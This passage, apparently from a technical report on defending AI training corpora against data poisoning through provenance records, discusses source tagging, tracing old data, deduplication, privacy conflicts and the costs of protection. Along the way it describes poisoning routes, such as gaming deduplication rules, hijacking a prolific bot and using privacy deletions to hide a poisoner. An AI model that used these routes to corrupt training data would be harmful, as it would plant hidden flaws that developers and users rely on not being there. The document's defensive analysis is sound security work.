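Another way to avoid retraining is to have the model identify its own sources. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model trained to add a tag to each answer showing which data it came from. In a test with 200 questions, tagged answers took only slightly longer than ordinary ones. However, the model predicts the tags rather than reading them from a record, so an attacker might be able to poison them as well.

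### The labour of tracing old data

Adding provenance to a new pipeline may take little code. Xue needed about five lines for each of the two tools. But this code only passes on information that the source already provides, and OriginBlame can so far read only Wikipedia's source format on its own. Somebody would have to write and maintain a reader for each scientific repository. Padovani and colleagues think developers neglect provenance partly because it takes considerable work and the benefits are not immediate.

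Provenance is harder to add to data that has already been processed. OriginBlame cannot add links to such a dataset, because the standard tools for turning text into tokens discard author information. The developer would have to reprocess the original files, if they still exist. If software could match 99% of the 10 billion documents to their sources, 100 million would remain. Checking those by hand, at one minute each, would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work.

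Grouping the unmatched documents by website or depositor helps here too. If there were 50,000 of these sources, spending an hour on each would take 25 person-years, which a large company could pay for but a university laboratory could not. Some sources will still be impossible to trace because the laboratory has closed or the depositor has died. Labeling their documents "origin unknown" is better than guessing, since a wrong guess could later lead investigators to an innocent person. The developer can then limit how much of the corpus has no known origin. Hashing old data now is still worthwhile because it lets the developer detect any later change.

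Edits also break links, because an edited record no longer matches its old hash. OriginBlame can repair these links by matching each edited record to the most similar old one. When Xue edited a tenth of the records, deleted some and added others, the software recovered 96% to 98% of the links. This helps with honest corrections, but if someone poisoned a record by changing a few words, the new version would probably still resemble the old one and inherit the original author's name. Treating every edit as a new entry, as the government guidance recommends, would avoid this.

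### Lineage lost in deduplication and mixing

Removing duplicates can erase useful records of where data came from. Suppose 40 laboratories deposit nearly identical copies of a gene, and the deduplication program keeps only the copy from account 417. The corpus then appears to have only one source for the gene, although the developer could have checked that copy against 39 others. If the developer later removes account 417's data, the gene disappears from the corpus even though clean copies existed.

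An attacker could exploit the rule for choosing which copy to keep. The Evo 2 team's program favored longer, more complete genomes, so an attacker might submit a slightly longer version of a well-known genome, hoping to replace the honest one. Keeping a list of the discarded copies would help expose this and would take little storage. Even if the developer of the 15-trillion-token corpus had removed 20 billion duplicates, an 8-byte identifier for each would take only 160 gigabytes.

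Mixing causes a different problem, because the large files used for training may not show where each document came from. OriginBlame keeps a separate list of the documents in order, with the length of each. If the first three documents contain 900, 1,200 and 700 tokens, then token 2,000 belongs to the second, which ends at token 2,100. The list is small, but it becomes wrong if a later program reorders the file without updating the list.

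In some sources, contributions are too mixed to separate using lineage. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, Xue found that one maintenance bot had contributed to 7,953. If an attacker had taken over that bot, recalling every page it edited would remove most of the sample. To remove only the bot's changes, the developer would need a record of each edit.

### Conflicts with privacy

A record detailed enough to trace a poisoner also identifies everyone else who contributed. OriginBlame stores names and email addresses, and Xue warns that someone could misuse it to target individual contributors. The paper suggests replacing the names with hashes and keeping the list that matches hashes to names in a separate, encrypted file.

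An ordinary hash does little to hide someone's identity when there are few possible inputs. Someone with a list of 5,000 depositors could hash every name and email address and see which ones match. Chen and colleagues use ordinary hashes for patients and other participants, which has the same weakness. If a hospital identified patients by ten-digit numbers, one computer could try all 10 billion in under an hour. Random identifiers and hashes that include a secret key avoid this problem, as long as the hospital protects the key or the list linking identifiers to patients.

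Requests for deletion under privacy laws also conflict with an append-only log. As a compromise, a repository can put only random identifiers in the log and, on request, delete the entry stored elsewhere that connects an identifier to a person. But investigators can then no longer trace that person's deposits to a name, so an attacker could poison a corpus and ask the repository to delete the evidence of who did it. European law lets organisations keep personal data that they need for legal claims, but a repository might not know it has a claim when the request arrives.

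### What each level of protection would cost

The table applies these estimates to the trillion-parameter model and assumes 5,000 depositing accounts. A developer could adopt most of the measures separately.

| Protection | Approximate cost | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed list of file hashes | 11 hours on one core for each full check, and a few megabytes | Altered downloads, replaced label files and changes made after signing |
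| Origin record for every document | 10 to 15 terabytes, and data preparation 1% to 41% slower in Xue's tests | Poison from identifiable accounts, which the developer can trace and recall |
| Append-only log with outside witnesses | 17 hours to build the tree, 32 bytes per saved root, and independent staff | Insiders who rewrite or delete entries later |
| Checked identities for depositors | 5,000 hours of work at one hour per account | Large numbers of fake accounts |
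| Logged seed and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | At least 2 petabytes | Poison that enters late in training, which the developer can remove by going back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Secure hardware | Up to 8% slower in small tests by Spoczynski and colleagues, with limited support for graphics processors | Tampering with a program while it runs |
| Replaying 1% of training steps | About 1% more computation, plus the cost of fingerprinting every step | Insiders who train on undeclared data over many steps |
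| Source-by-source tests with small models | About 0.7% as much computation as the main run | Poison that lowers accuracy and comes from a few sources |
| Source-by-source tests with full-sized models | About 5,000 times as much computation as the main run | The same attacks, including effects that small models do not show |
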